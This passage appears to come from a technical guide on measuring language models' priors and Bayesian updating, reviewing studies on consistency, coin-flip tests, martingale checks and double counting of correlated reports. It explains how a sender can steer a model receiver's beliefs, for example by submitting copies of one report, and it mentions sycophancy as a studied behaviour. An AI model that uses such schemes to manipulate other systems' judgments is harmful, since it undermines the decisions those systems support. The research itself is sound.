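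The example comes from Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, who tested Gemini and two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, on forecasting questions. They checked three requirements with ten scenarios each:

- **Normalization:** the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1.
- **Monotonicity:** an event that implies another is not the more probable of the two. Gemini gave 80 percent to Nvidia's share price closing below $150 during 2026, but 90 percent to its closing below $140.
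- **Extensionality:** two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. Gemini put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan at 3 percent, and the chance of a death toll in "four figures" at 10 percent.

When each question had its own conversation, the models violated the requirement in more than half of the scenarios for almost every pairing of model and requirement. When the questions followed one another in a single conversation, violations fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

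The figure for separate conversations overstates the disagreement, because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation. Suppose a model has a steady belief of 0.5 and states 0.45, 0.50 or 0.55 with equal probability. It would fail the normalization test 67 percent of the time, because its answers for an event and the event's negation often wouldn't add up to exactly 1. The monotonicity test is also strict, since it covers six nested events and a single pair out of order counts as a failure. And some of the paraphrases differ in meaning. A court can "block" a rule temporarily without "striking it down", so Qwen's probabilities of 70 percent for the first and 60 percent for the second may be consistent. But noise of this size can't account for Gemini's answers about Taiwan.

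The low figure for a single conversation also needs careful interpretation. A model that has already answered 0.35 can subtract it from 1 and answer 0.65, and the two answers will be consistent even if the 0.35 was arbitrary. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a common representation that persists between conversations. For a designer, this means the first number in a conversation tends to constrain the later ones, but another conversation may start from a different number.

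*Dutch Books for Language Models* measures the size of the contradictions by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee for each unit staked. This equals the smallest amount by which each stated probability would have to be allowed to change for all of them to become consistent. Gemini's answers about Taiwan would score 0.115, because lowering both by that amount makes them add up to 1. The study asked 15 models about 14 overlapping events in the next day's return on a stock, with a separate conversation for each event. Average scores ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored worse than GPT-OSS-120B.

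A score of 0.002 is encouraging because it is well below the error of 0.01 that made the prosecutor's scheme fail. GPT-OSS-120B scored below 0.01 on 94 of the 100 combinations of stock and day. These low scores are compatible with a high count of violations, because the score was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100.

However, the model's consistency depended on the prompt. The researchers added a short note from the user that should not have affected the forecast. Remarks about morning coffee or a phone battery at 70 percent made the answers less consistent with each other. Irrelevant details could raise the inconsistency score about tenfold, and the largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a stated gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. Each note accompanied all 14 questions, so the score measures how inconsistent the answers were with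 each other, not how far the note moved any one of them.

Ninety-five percent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, so random variation was not the main cause of the inconsistency, and averaging helped only a little. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all of the inconsistency.

### Whether an unstated belief lasts through a conversation

Even within one conversation, a model may not hold on to something it has never written down. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of twenty questions. One model secretly chose a target from ten numbers or ten things, and another tried to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the first model there which target it had chosen, so that the question could not affect the game.

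The target changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o named a different number after 43 percent of the turns and a different thing after 23 percent, although its visible answers never contradicted one another. Letting a model reason first reduced the changes in some cases and increased them in others. Training a Qwen model to keep its target cut the changes from 37 to 14 percent of turns, but its visible answers still contained contradictions in every game.

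A mixture would behave in much the same way. A model that has not chosen a target, and only answers in ways that fit some of the candidates, will name whichever remaining candidate is most probable at that moment. The stored vectors that Beckmann and Butlin describe could in principle carry a secret choice forward, but they did not do so reliably in these games. A prior about the world may last better than a secret number, since the model learned it in training and did not have to pick it at random. The models in the study also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Luo and colleagues report that the target stays fixed when the conversation states it, which suggests that stating a prior in the conversation could keep it fixed too.

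### How to test for a usable prior

A prior is usable if it varies less across the prompts the model will receive than the scheme can tolerate, so the designer should work out that tolerance first. The prosecutor's best scheme fails if he overestimates the judge's prior at all. But if he cuts x, the chance that an innocent defendant draws "guilty", from 3/7 to 1/3, a "guilty" message triples the judge's odds of guilt, and she convicts on it whenever her prior is at least 0.25. He loses about seven convictions per 100 defendants, but the scheme still works if he has overestimated her prior by up to 0.05.

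He then asks the model for the probability of guilt under varied conditions, such as five paraphrases of the case and four system prompts (the developer's instructions that precede the user's first message). Ten fresh conversations for each combination make 200 calls. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, as Yamin and colleagues found, the average of the 40 answers to one paraphrase has a standard error of about 0.016. Paraphrase averages between 0.28 and 0.32 could easily come from one prior of 0.3, and the scheme can tolerate the difference. If one paraphrase averages 0.22, the model has no single prior that suits this scheme, and asking more times will not change that. He should compare the system prompts in the same way, and then the individual combinations, since a paraphrase may matter only under one of the prompts.

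Several additions make the test more informative:

- **Negation.** One of the paraphrases should ask for the probability of innocence. Subtracting its average from 1 gives another estimate of the prior, and working with averages avoids penalizing the model for noise.
- **The spread of the answers.** A cluster around 0.2 and another around 0.6 suggest two personas, while a single hump suggests noise.
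- **Empty messages.** The designer can add a message that is written in the style he plans to use but says nothing about the case. If the answer moves, the style is doing the work.
- **Unrelated claims.** If a change of style switches the persona, other beliefs on which the personas differ should move as well, as the number of states did with the bird names.
- **Longer conversations.** A prior measured in a fresh conversation may not survive an hour of emotional talk, so the designer should repeat the test at the point where the message will arrive.

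### What to do when there is no single prior

The simplest remedy is to state the prior in the prompt, for example by telling the model that 30 percent of such defendants are guilty. Filbry and colleagues do this in part of their work on updating, because the correct posterior depends on the receiver's prior. In the example with two personas, a stated prior of 0.4 solves the problem if both personas accept it, since the average is then 0.4 whatever their weights. If each moves only halfway, to 0.3 and 0.5, the same empty message still raises the belief to 0.45. The designer should therefore repeat the test with the prior in the prompt, and check the model's decisions as well as its stated probabilities.

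A designer who wants to work with the model's own opinion rather than replace it can ask for that opinion at the start of the conversation and leave the answer in the text, where it is likely to constrain what follows. The prosecutor would announce in advance that he will set x to p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the judge has just stated. A judge who states 0.2 gets x = 1/4, and one who states 0.3 gets x = 3/7. To keep his commitment, the prosecutor has to fix this rule before he knows anything about the defendant's guilt. The evidence for this approach comes from studies of whether stated answers agree with each other, which don't establish that the stated number governs what the model does once evidence arrives.

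A designer who controls the whole prompt can also keep the persona steady by using one system prompt and one template, and can measure the prior only under those conditions. For pretrained models, Kang and colleagues recommend a long life story over a short list of traits, because a short list fits many different people. A designer with access to the weights could use a method from Lu and colleagues, which keeps activations within their normal range along the direction associated with the Assistant persona. The method reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable, but a designer would have to test whether it also steadies the models' probabilities.

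None of this helps when someone else writes the system prompt, or when the message reaches the model in the middle of a conversation the designer can't see. The designer then faces a range of possible priors and has to choose a scheme that works acceptably across all of them.

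## How to test a model's updates against Bayes' rule

A designer needs to know both a receiver's prior and how a message will change it. If a language model followed Bayes' rule, the designer could calculate the change from the prior and the signaling scheme. In 2021, Xie and colleagues gave a reason to think models might follow the rule. They proposed that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, is implicit Bayesian inference. On this view, the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share and uses it to predict what comes next.

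Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, point out that much of the research in this tradition used tasks with no known posterior, so nobody could tell how closely the models followed Bayes' rule. Where the correct posterior is known, a tester can compare the model's answer with it. Otherwise, the tester can calculate a posterior from the model's own prior and likelihoods, or just check whether the model's beliefs drift in a predictable direction.

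### Comparing answers with a known posterior

The tester describes a small world so completely that only one answer is correct. For example, a coin lands heads with some unknown probability, and at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After t flips, h of them heads, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next flip is heads as

(h + 1) / (t + 2)

With a uniform prior on a coin's bias, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 16/22, or about 0.73, that the next flip is heads after 15 heads in 20 flips. The model's error is the absolute difference between its probability and this number.

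*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) ran this test on seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model received 100 flips, one per turn, from coins whose true probability of heads was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. After each flip, the researchers read the token probabilities of the two answers, swapping the order of the options to cancel any preference for one position. The models usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved toward 0 or 1 when the correct probability was still moderate. Putting all the flips in one prompt visibly changed the smaller models' answers, although the evidence was the same.

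Gupta and colleagues tested what small open models believed about a coin before seeing any flips. Every model favored heads across 50 ways of asking. Models without instruction training generally gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 percent, whatever bias the prompt stated. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, mostly when the stated bias was close to 0 or 100 percent. Stating a prior in the prompt may therefore not make a model adopt it. Showing the models flips worked better. Three flips helped considerably, but even 100 did not bring the models all the way to the right answer.

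Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from biased priors, not faulty updates. A biased prior can look like a faulty update. Suppose a model starts out giving heads a probability of 0.7, as firmly as if it had already seen 7 heads in 10 flips. After 5 heads in 20 real flips, Bayes' rule gives 12/30 = 0.40. The formula above, which assumes an even prior, gives 6/22 = 0.27, so a tester using it would think the model had underreacted. The gap shrinks with more data. After 25 heads in 100 flips, the two answers are 0.29 and 0.25, so a prior of ordinary strength can't explain large errors late in a long sequence, such as the overconfidence of the larger models in *BayesBench*.

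Gupta and colleagues also found signs of a different update rule. They showed models 50 flips from a coin with a 0.75 probability of heads, then 50 from a coin with a 0.25 probability. They fitted a rule that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor γ with each new flip. Bayes' rule for an unchanging coin has γ = 1, but the best fits ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. At 0.91, the latest flip eventually makes up 9 percent of the estimate, and at 0.31 it makes up 69 percent. For a Bayesian who assumes the coin never changes, the fiftieth flip makes up about 2 percent. However, the coin did change, and a Bayesian who thought it might would also discount old flips, so a γ below 1 could reflect either a faulty rule or a reasonable assumption about the coin.

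The choice of reference posterior matters in more complex settings too. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain compared two Bayesian posteriors with 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs during poker games. One posterior used only the cards, and the other also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the first, so a tester who ignored the opponent's actions would judge the model a little more Bayesian.

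Passing a test of this kind shows that a model can update correctly when the probabilities are simple or stated. It may still fail when it has to judge how strongly a forensic report points to guilt. A single probability also doesn't show how firmly the model holds it. A model that answers 0.5 after one head and one tail, and again after 50 of each, is right both times, but the next few flips should change its answer much less after 50 of each.

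Despite these limits, the test suits a designer well because the likelihoods in a signaling scheme are known. The prosecutor can put the prior of 0.3 and the error rate of his investigation in the prompt, then check, rather than assume, that the judge reaches 0.5 after "guilty". Filbry and colleagues tested models from several families and release years in a game of twenty questions and in a synthetic environment called ProteinWorld. Without reasoning, the models did not update accurately in either, even where a simple formula gave the answer. They did much better in reasoning mode.

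### Comparing answers with the model's own probabilities

Most evidence has no agreed likelihood. A tester can instead ask the model for its prior P(H), for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, P(E | H), and for the same probability if the claim is false, P(E | not H). Bayes' rule then implies the posterior

P(H | E) = P(H) P(E | H) / [P(H) P(E | H) + P(not H) P(E | not H)]

Suppose a model assigns a hypothesis a prior probability of 0.3, and assigns the evidence a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, its posterior should be 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. If it gives 0.75 instead, it has updated as if the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 7, when its own answers imply 4. The tester should ask for each number in a separate conversation, so that the model can't calculate the posterior from its earlier answers.

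*BASIL* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. It defines a belief as the probability a model states, without assuming that the number matches anything inside the model. The test therefore covers only the model's statements, not its other behavior.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) sums up many such comparisons in one score, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. It is the correlation between the changes in a model's log-odds and the changes that Bayes' rule implies from its own likelihoods. The score doesn't measure the size of the updates, which matters to a designer. If a judge's log-odds always move exactly half as far as they should, she still gets a perfect score of 1. But when the prosecutor's "guilty" message arrives with a likelihood ratio of 7/3, she multiplies her odds by only the square root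 of that, about 1.53. Her belief rises from 0.3 to only 0.40, so she acquits.

A model can also be consistent and still be wrong about the world. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of having models combine evidence with their beliefs, and measured how far each result departed from a Bayesian update. Some methods came close to Bayes' rule, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better on the task than exact Bayesian ones.

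Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the probabilities the models start from are inaccurate. Suppose a model acting as a judge starts with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. It treats a piece of evidence as four times as likely under guilt as under innocence, when the true ratio is only two. Exact Bayesian updating would take the model to 0.63, but the correct answer is 0.46. If the model states 0.5, it fails the test even though it is close to the correct answer. A designer who predicted the model's behavior from its stated likelihoods would expect a probability well above the threshold for conviction, but the model's answer is right at the threshold.

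A model can pass a test against Bayes' rule without weighing the evidence. If it assigns the evidence zero probability when the claim is false, the likelihood ratio is infinite and the posterior must be 1 for any nonzero prior. A model that follows a flat rule, such as "this result proves guilt", will then agree with Bayes' rule. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found something like this in two models, using a scenario about a doctor and a nurse from a 2019 experiment with people. Both models came close to the posteriors implied by their other answers, but those answers looked more like rules than graded probabilities. The order of the questions also had a substantial effect on the models' stated posteriors, so a model might pass under one order and fail under another.

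A simpler version of the test checks only the direction of the update, so it doesn't need likelihoods. Supporting evidence should raise the model's confidence, opposing evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it alone. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, checked this with two OpenAI models by placing different passages before questions in science, trivia and arithmetic. The models stated these average levels of confidence on the science questions:

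| Passage before the question | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Supporting | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Supporting, with some sentences also contradicted | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Every sentence replaced by a conflicting one | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Taken from another science question | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Supporting passages had the expected effect. Adding contradictions to them made almost no difference, so the models seem to have picked out the helpful sentences and ignored the others. Irrelevant passages lowered confidence more than conflicting ones did, which is more worrying for a designer. De Clippel and Zhang had warned that an uninformative message might move a non-Bayesian receiver, and that apparently happened here. Irrelevant passages from a different field had less effect, which suggests that the models mistook the ones on related topics for evidence.

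However, these numbers don't always measure confidence in the same claim, because the models rated whatever answer they gave, and that answer could change with the passage. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 67 percent of the time without a passage and 53 percent with an irrelevant one, so it must have switched some answers. Part of the fall in confidence may therefore come from rating a different claim. A tester can avoid this by naming the claim in advance and asking for its probability each time.

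### Checking the martingale property

The martingale property says that a receiver should not expect its belief to move in either direction. If P(m) is the probability that the receiver gives to message m, then

sum over all messages of P(m) × P(H | m) = P(H)

This is Bayes plausibility, which Yamin and colleagues, for example, test using facts about a patient. To apply it, a tester doesn't have to know the correct posterior or ask the model how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis.

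If a receiver violates this condition, a sender can move its average belief by the choice of signals alone. Take a judge who overreacts by squaring every likelihood ratio. The prosecutor's investigation returns "guilty" for all guilty defendants and for three in seven of the innocent. A defense lawyer might prefer one that returns "innocent" for all innocent defendants and for half of the guilty. The judge starts at 0.3 and knows how each investigation works:

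| Investigation | Message | Probability of message | Bayesian judge | Overreacting judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's | "Guilty" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Prosecutor's | "Innocent" | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average belief** | | | **0.30** | **0.42** |
| Defense lawyer's | "Guilty" | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Defense lawyer's | "Innocent" | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| **Average belief** | | | **0.30** | **0.23** |

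Neither lawyer lies and the defendants are the same, but the prosecutor raises the overreacting judge's average belief by 0.12 and the defense lawyer lowers it by 0.07.

A receiver can satisfy the martingale property and still update badly. A receiver that never changes its belief satisfies it, and so does a judge who always moves halfway from her prior to the correct posterior. Under the prosecutor's scheme, this judge moves to 0.40 after "guilty" and 0.15 after "innocent", which average to her prior (0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30), but she never convicts because 0.40 is too low. A designer who finds no violation knows that the scheme won't shift the receiver's average belief, but still has to check that each message moves the belief to the level the scheme requires.

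The test can also go wrong if the receiver's updated beliefs are averaged using probabilities other than her own. Suppose 90 percent of defendants are guilty, but the judge's prior is 0.3. She will hear "guilty" much more often than she expects, and her average belief will rise even if she follows Bayes' rule exactly. Testers can avoid this by having the model generate the data itself, so that the messages arrive with the probabilities the model gives them.

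### Tests on data the model generates

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate the idea with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The model could predict patient 51 directly, or it could first invent results for other patients and then predict patient 51. Since the invented results contain no new information, the two predictions should agree on average. Let Z₁ to Zₙ be the observed data. The condition, for every number of steps k and every possible value z, is

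P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

If a model fails this condition, its beliefs change in response to data it made up, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucination". They also prove that a Bayesian who treats the patients as interchangeable must satisfy the condition, so a model that violates it is not that kind of Bayesian.

One study tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, up to GPT-4. In one experiment, the models saw 50 coin flips and generated more. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100, the models left that range more often. That increase alone is weak evidence against a Bayesian update rule, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1 percent chance of error at each step has a 22 percent chance of at least one error over 25 steps and a 63 percent chance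 over 100.

The other experiments are harder to explain this way. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the condition within 50 steps. In a simulated clinic, 70 percent of patients with a symptom had a disease, compared with 30 percent of patients without the symptom. After reading verbal descriptions of 80 patients, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both departed from the Bayesian reference while generating 40 more. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, contrary to what Xie and colleagues had proposed.

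Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers kept in the prompt, and recorded the token probabilities at each step. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers began the prompt with five independent answers from the same model. Further training that rewarded the model for matching its own later probabilities also reduced the drift.

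Kim, Lee and colleagues describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, but their accuracy figures give some reason to doubt this. Llama answered 78 percent of commonsense questions correctly when asked directly, but only 50 percent when its answer came from a long run without the five independent answers. With those answers in the prompt, it again scored 78 percent. A run can apparently settle on a stable belief that is considerably less accurate than the one it started from. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, which is another reason to take repeated readings in fresh conversations.

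### Tests on outside data

A designer's messages come from the scheme, not from the model, so tests on outside data are closer to the intended use. Economists have a statistic for this purpose called excess movement, which compares how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty it removes:

excess movement = average of (new belief − old belief)² − average fall in p(1 − p)

Here p is the belief, and p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. For a Bayesian whose probabilities match the data, movement and reduction are equal. Under the prosecutor's scheme, both are 0.06 for such a Bayesian. The judge who squares likelihood ratios has a movement of 0.132 and a reduction of 0.084, so her excess movement is 0.048.

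The statistic can miss a violation of Bayes' rule. For a single update, it equals the shift in average belief times (1 − 2 × prior), so it is zero at a prior of 0.5 no matter how far the average belief moves. A tester should therefore use claims with a range of priors and also check the average belief.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied excess movement and a regression measure called the Martingale Score to reasoning models that were choosing experiments. The models made surprisingly little use of background knowledge in the prompt. The tests suggested that they overreacted to results rather than clinging to their priors, since the first batch of results overwrote most of the prior belief and later updates were closer to those of a rational agent. But when the data come from outside the model, an overconfident prior can produce the same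 pattern even in a perfect Bayesian, because the results will surprise it more than it expected.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Some of these studies find nearly Bayesian models and others find serious violations. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

Falck and colleagues saw coherent behavior at first and problems later, while Kim, Lee and colleagues saw early drift that then settled. This is probably because Falck's models were given 50 flips before they generated anything, while Llama started with a question and no answers. Llama's early drift mostly went away once the prompt held five answers. In both cases the models were steadier when the text already contained examples of the data, which a receiver that gets one message about an unfamiliar case doesn't have.

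Coin flips are also easy evidence, because the model only needs to count them. A passage about a scientific question is harder to use, because the model has to decide whether it is relevant at all, and its likelihood ratio isn't obvious. In *BayesBench*, larger models got better at working out hidden facts, such as what type of moviegoer had produced a set of ratings, but did not reliably turn them into good predictions of how that person would rate another movie. Some gap between the models and the Bayesian reference was inevitable in that task, because the reference had more detailed information. When models judged social conflicts, they sided with the user more if they were talking to the user than if they only read the same evidence.

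Whether a model appears to follow Bayes' rule also depends on how researchers measure its beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared beliefs that models stated during games with beliefs read from their internal activity. In the early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones, but they followed it less closely as the games went on. Kim, Kim and Thorne found that evidence from more reliable sources or better experiments raised the confidence their models stated, but not the token probabilities of their answers. Someone designing information to steer these models would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether its source matters, depending on which measure they used.

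Most of the models in these studies are old or small. Falck and colleagues used models released by 2023, and the coin-flip studies used open models with at most 70 billion weights. The exact error sizes they report probably don't apply to current systems. But Filbry and colleagues found that models released over several years updated inaccurately when they answered without reasoning, so a designer can't assume that a newer model updates accurately when it has to answer immediately.

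### Whether models are Bayesian on average

In *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization*, Chlon and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the findings. According to the blog post *Are LLMs Truly Bayesian?* (2025), their claim is that models look Bayesian on average but not in each individual case. One source of variation is the order of the evidence. A Bayesian who considers a set of coin flips interchangeable reaches the same posterior in any order, while a language model may not. The claim would then be that the model's answers are right when averaged over all the orders.

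Existing tests give this only limited support. Falck and colleagues averaged over many generated sequences and still found violations. The larger models in *BayesBench* were still overconfident when results were averaged over repeated trials. These findings count against the broad claim that averaging makes models Bayesian. But neither study tested the narrower claim that a model is Bayesian when its answers are averaged over the possible orders of a fixed set of evidence. A tester could do so by shuffling the same 20 flips into 50 random orders and comparing the average answer with the exact posterior.

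Even if the narrower claim is true, it helps a designer less than it seems to. Suppose a judge reads two reports and reaches 0.45 in one order and 0.55 in the other. Her average is the 0.5 that the prosecutor's scheme requires, but she convicts only in the order that takes her to 0.55. Someone using the model to make forecasts could run both orders and average the results. But a receiver that reads the evidence once acts on the belief produced by that one order, so the designer has to test the order the receiver will see.

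## Copies, paraphrases and reports from one source

The coin flips and messages in these tests were usually independent evidence. Outside a test, evidence often overlaps, as when ten newspapers print the same agency story. A receiver double counts if it treats copies, or reports from one source, as independent evidence.

Suppose a report on some claim is right 65 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Its likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.35, or 13/7, so it moves a prior of 0.5 to 0.65. Three independent reports that agree multiply the odds by (13/7)³, about 6.4, and move the same prior to 0.865. Three copies of one report should leave the belief at 0.65, because the second and third will match the first whether the claim is true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1.

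A sender can exploit this mistake. Suppose the prosecutor has a forensic test that is right 65 percent of the time. When it returns "guilty", the judge's probability of guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.44, and she acquits. If he submits the result twice and she counts it twice, her probability rises to 0.60, and she convicts. The test returns "guilty" for 44 percent of defendants, so submitting each result twice raises his conviction rate from zero to 44 percent. She makes the same error as the judge who squared every likelihood ratio, but here the prosecutor sets the exponent by choosing how many copies to submit.

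When people make this error, economists call it correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann's *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) is a standard study of it.

### How much a second report from one source is worth

Most related reports fall between copies and independent evidence. Suppose a clinic runs one blood sample through a machine three times. Repeating the test can reveal machine errors, but not that the sample came from the wrong patient. A repeat adds some evidence, but less than a test on a fresh sample would.

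Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a small artificial world that works this way. A hidden state is either 0 or 1. A source reads it correctly with probability a, and then issues three reports. Each report repeats the source's reading, except that with probability e it flips to the opposite value. A single report is therefore correct with probability

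r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The researchers kept r at 0.65 and varied the dependence, which is the correlation between whether one report from a source is correct and whether another is. If all three reports read 1, either the source read 1 and no report flipped, or it read 0 and all three did. The likelihood ratio of three agreeing reports is therefore

[a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³] / [(1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³]

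Dividing the logarithm of this ratio by the logarithm of 13/7 shows how many independent reports the three are worth:

| Dependence | a | e | Worth of three agreeing reports | Belief from an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.350 | 3 | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 0.749 | 0.199 | 1.702 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.688 | 0.101 | 1.274 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 |

At a dependence of 0.3, the second report is worth about half of an independent one, and the third less than a fifth. More reports would add little, because they can only reveal what the source read, and the source is right 75 percent of the time. From an even prior, no number of reports from this source should raise the belief above 0.75.

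If a source's three reports split two to one, the disagreeing pair cancels out and the three together count as exactly one report for the majority side. This holds for any degree of dependence short of full dependence, where the reports can't disagree. A receiver therefore needs to know how dependent the reports are only when they all agree.

A simpler formula applies to measurements with normally distributed errors. If k reports have errors with correlation ρ, they carry as much information as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent reports. For three reports, this gives 1.875 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.364 at 0.6. These values are close enough to those in the table for a rough estimate.

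### What models do when the prompt states the dependence

Shao and colleagues generated 2,976 cases, 744 at each level of dependence. Each case has a prior of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 and two independent sources, with three reports from each. The prompt gives the prior, the values of a, e and r, the level of dependence, and the source of every report, which is enough to calculate the exact posterior. They tested four commercial models: Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with a little reasoning, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna without reasoning. They also gave the cases to two open models, with a slightly different instruction on how to answer.

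From each model's answers, they estimated how much weight it gave a source whose three reports agreed, in units of one independent report:

| Model | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact weight** | **3** | **1.702** | **1.274** | **1** |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.997 | 1.700 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.275 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.908 | 2.640 | 2.177 | 2.914 |
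| GPT-6 Luna | 0.788 | 0.672 | 0.782 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.062 | 2.985 | 2.870 | 3.377 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.541 | 3.228 | 3.188 | 5.512 |

Opus and Sol gave 5,952 answers in total, and only three were more than 0.001 away from the exact posterior. A designer who can state the dependence in numbers could treat either model as a Bayesian in a task like this one.

Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. Part of this is general overreaction, since it gave three independent reports a weight of 3.9 instead of 3, which is 1.3 times the correct weight. But at full dependence it gave them a weight of 2.914 instead of 1, so it was also double counting. That weight takes an even prior to 0.86 instead of 0.65. The two open models made the same error on a larger scale.

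More than half of Luna's answers repeated the prior, including many cases in which the reports should have changed the belief. A model like this can appear to avoid double counting because it hardly updates on reports at all.

The weights for Haiku, Luna and the open models are averages over erratic answers, so they would predict any single answer poorly. The comparison also can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

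In 240 of the cases, the researchers replaced one report with either a word-for-word copy or a paraphrase of an earlier report from the same source. The prompt gave each report's origin, so the models did not have to detect the copying. Opus and Sol responded the same way to copies and paraphrases, and updated by the correct amount when given a new report instead. Haiku's updates for a new report were 1.2 to 2.8 times the correct size. Luna's response to a new report was too noisy to distinguish from no response.

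### When the prompt leaves the dependence vague

A designer rarely knows the dependence to two decimal places. In a later run on 998 of the cases, Shao and colleagues withheld a, e and the numerical value of the dependence. The prompt still gave the prior and the reliability of a single report, but described the dependence only as low, moderate, high or very high. Opus came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Each had done so in all 998 when the prompt included the numbers.

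This drop alone does not show that either model made an error. The researchers still compared the answers with the posterior for someone who knew the numbers, but the models had only a word. A Bayesian who reads "moderate" has to average over several possible strengths of dependence. Even with perfect arithmetic, the result would almost never be within 0.001 of the posterior for exactly 0.3.

The matches are also weak evidence of skill. In 276 of the 998 cases, the two sources cancel out, so the right answer is the prior, however dependent the sources are. A model could get these cases right without knowing what "moderate" means.

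The weights are more informative than the matches. In cases labeled "moderate", where the true dependence was 0.3, Opus gave an agreeing source a weight of 1.857 and Sol gave it 1.714, compared with the exact 1.702. From an even prior, Opus's weight leads to a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.74. Both models also reduced the weight when the label changed to "high". It would be fairer to ask each model what range of dependence it takes "moderate" to cover, then compare its posterior with the one that range implies.

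Error and ignorance can both make the prosecutor's scheme fail, so the size of the gap matters more to a designer than which of the two caused it. The designer can guard against this failure by stating in numbers how much the reports depend on each other, or by sending only one report from each source.

### An instruction to count each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested a precise version of this instruction, keeping all six reports in the prompt but telling the model to use only the earliest one from each source.

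Whether the rule is right depends on how dependent the reports are. Suppose the prior is even and all six reports read 1. If the reports are independent, the exact posterior is 0.976, but the rule gives 0.775 because it keeps only two reports and discards good evidence from reports that share a label. At full dependence, 0.775 is correct, and counting all six reports would wrongly give 0.976.

The effect on a model also depends on how well it did before the instruction. The researchers measured this with a paired comparison. They put the same case to the same model with and without the instruction and calculated

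gain = average of [(answer without − exact posterior)² − (answer with − exact posterior)²]

A positive gain means the instruction brought the model closer to the exact posterior. The results were:

| Model | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | −0.007 | +0.010 | +0.030 |
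| GPT-6 Luna | +0.014 | +0.002 | +0.005 | +0.003 |

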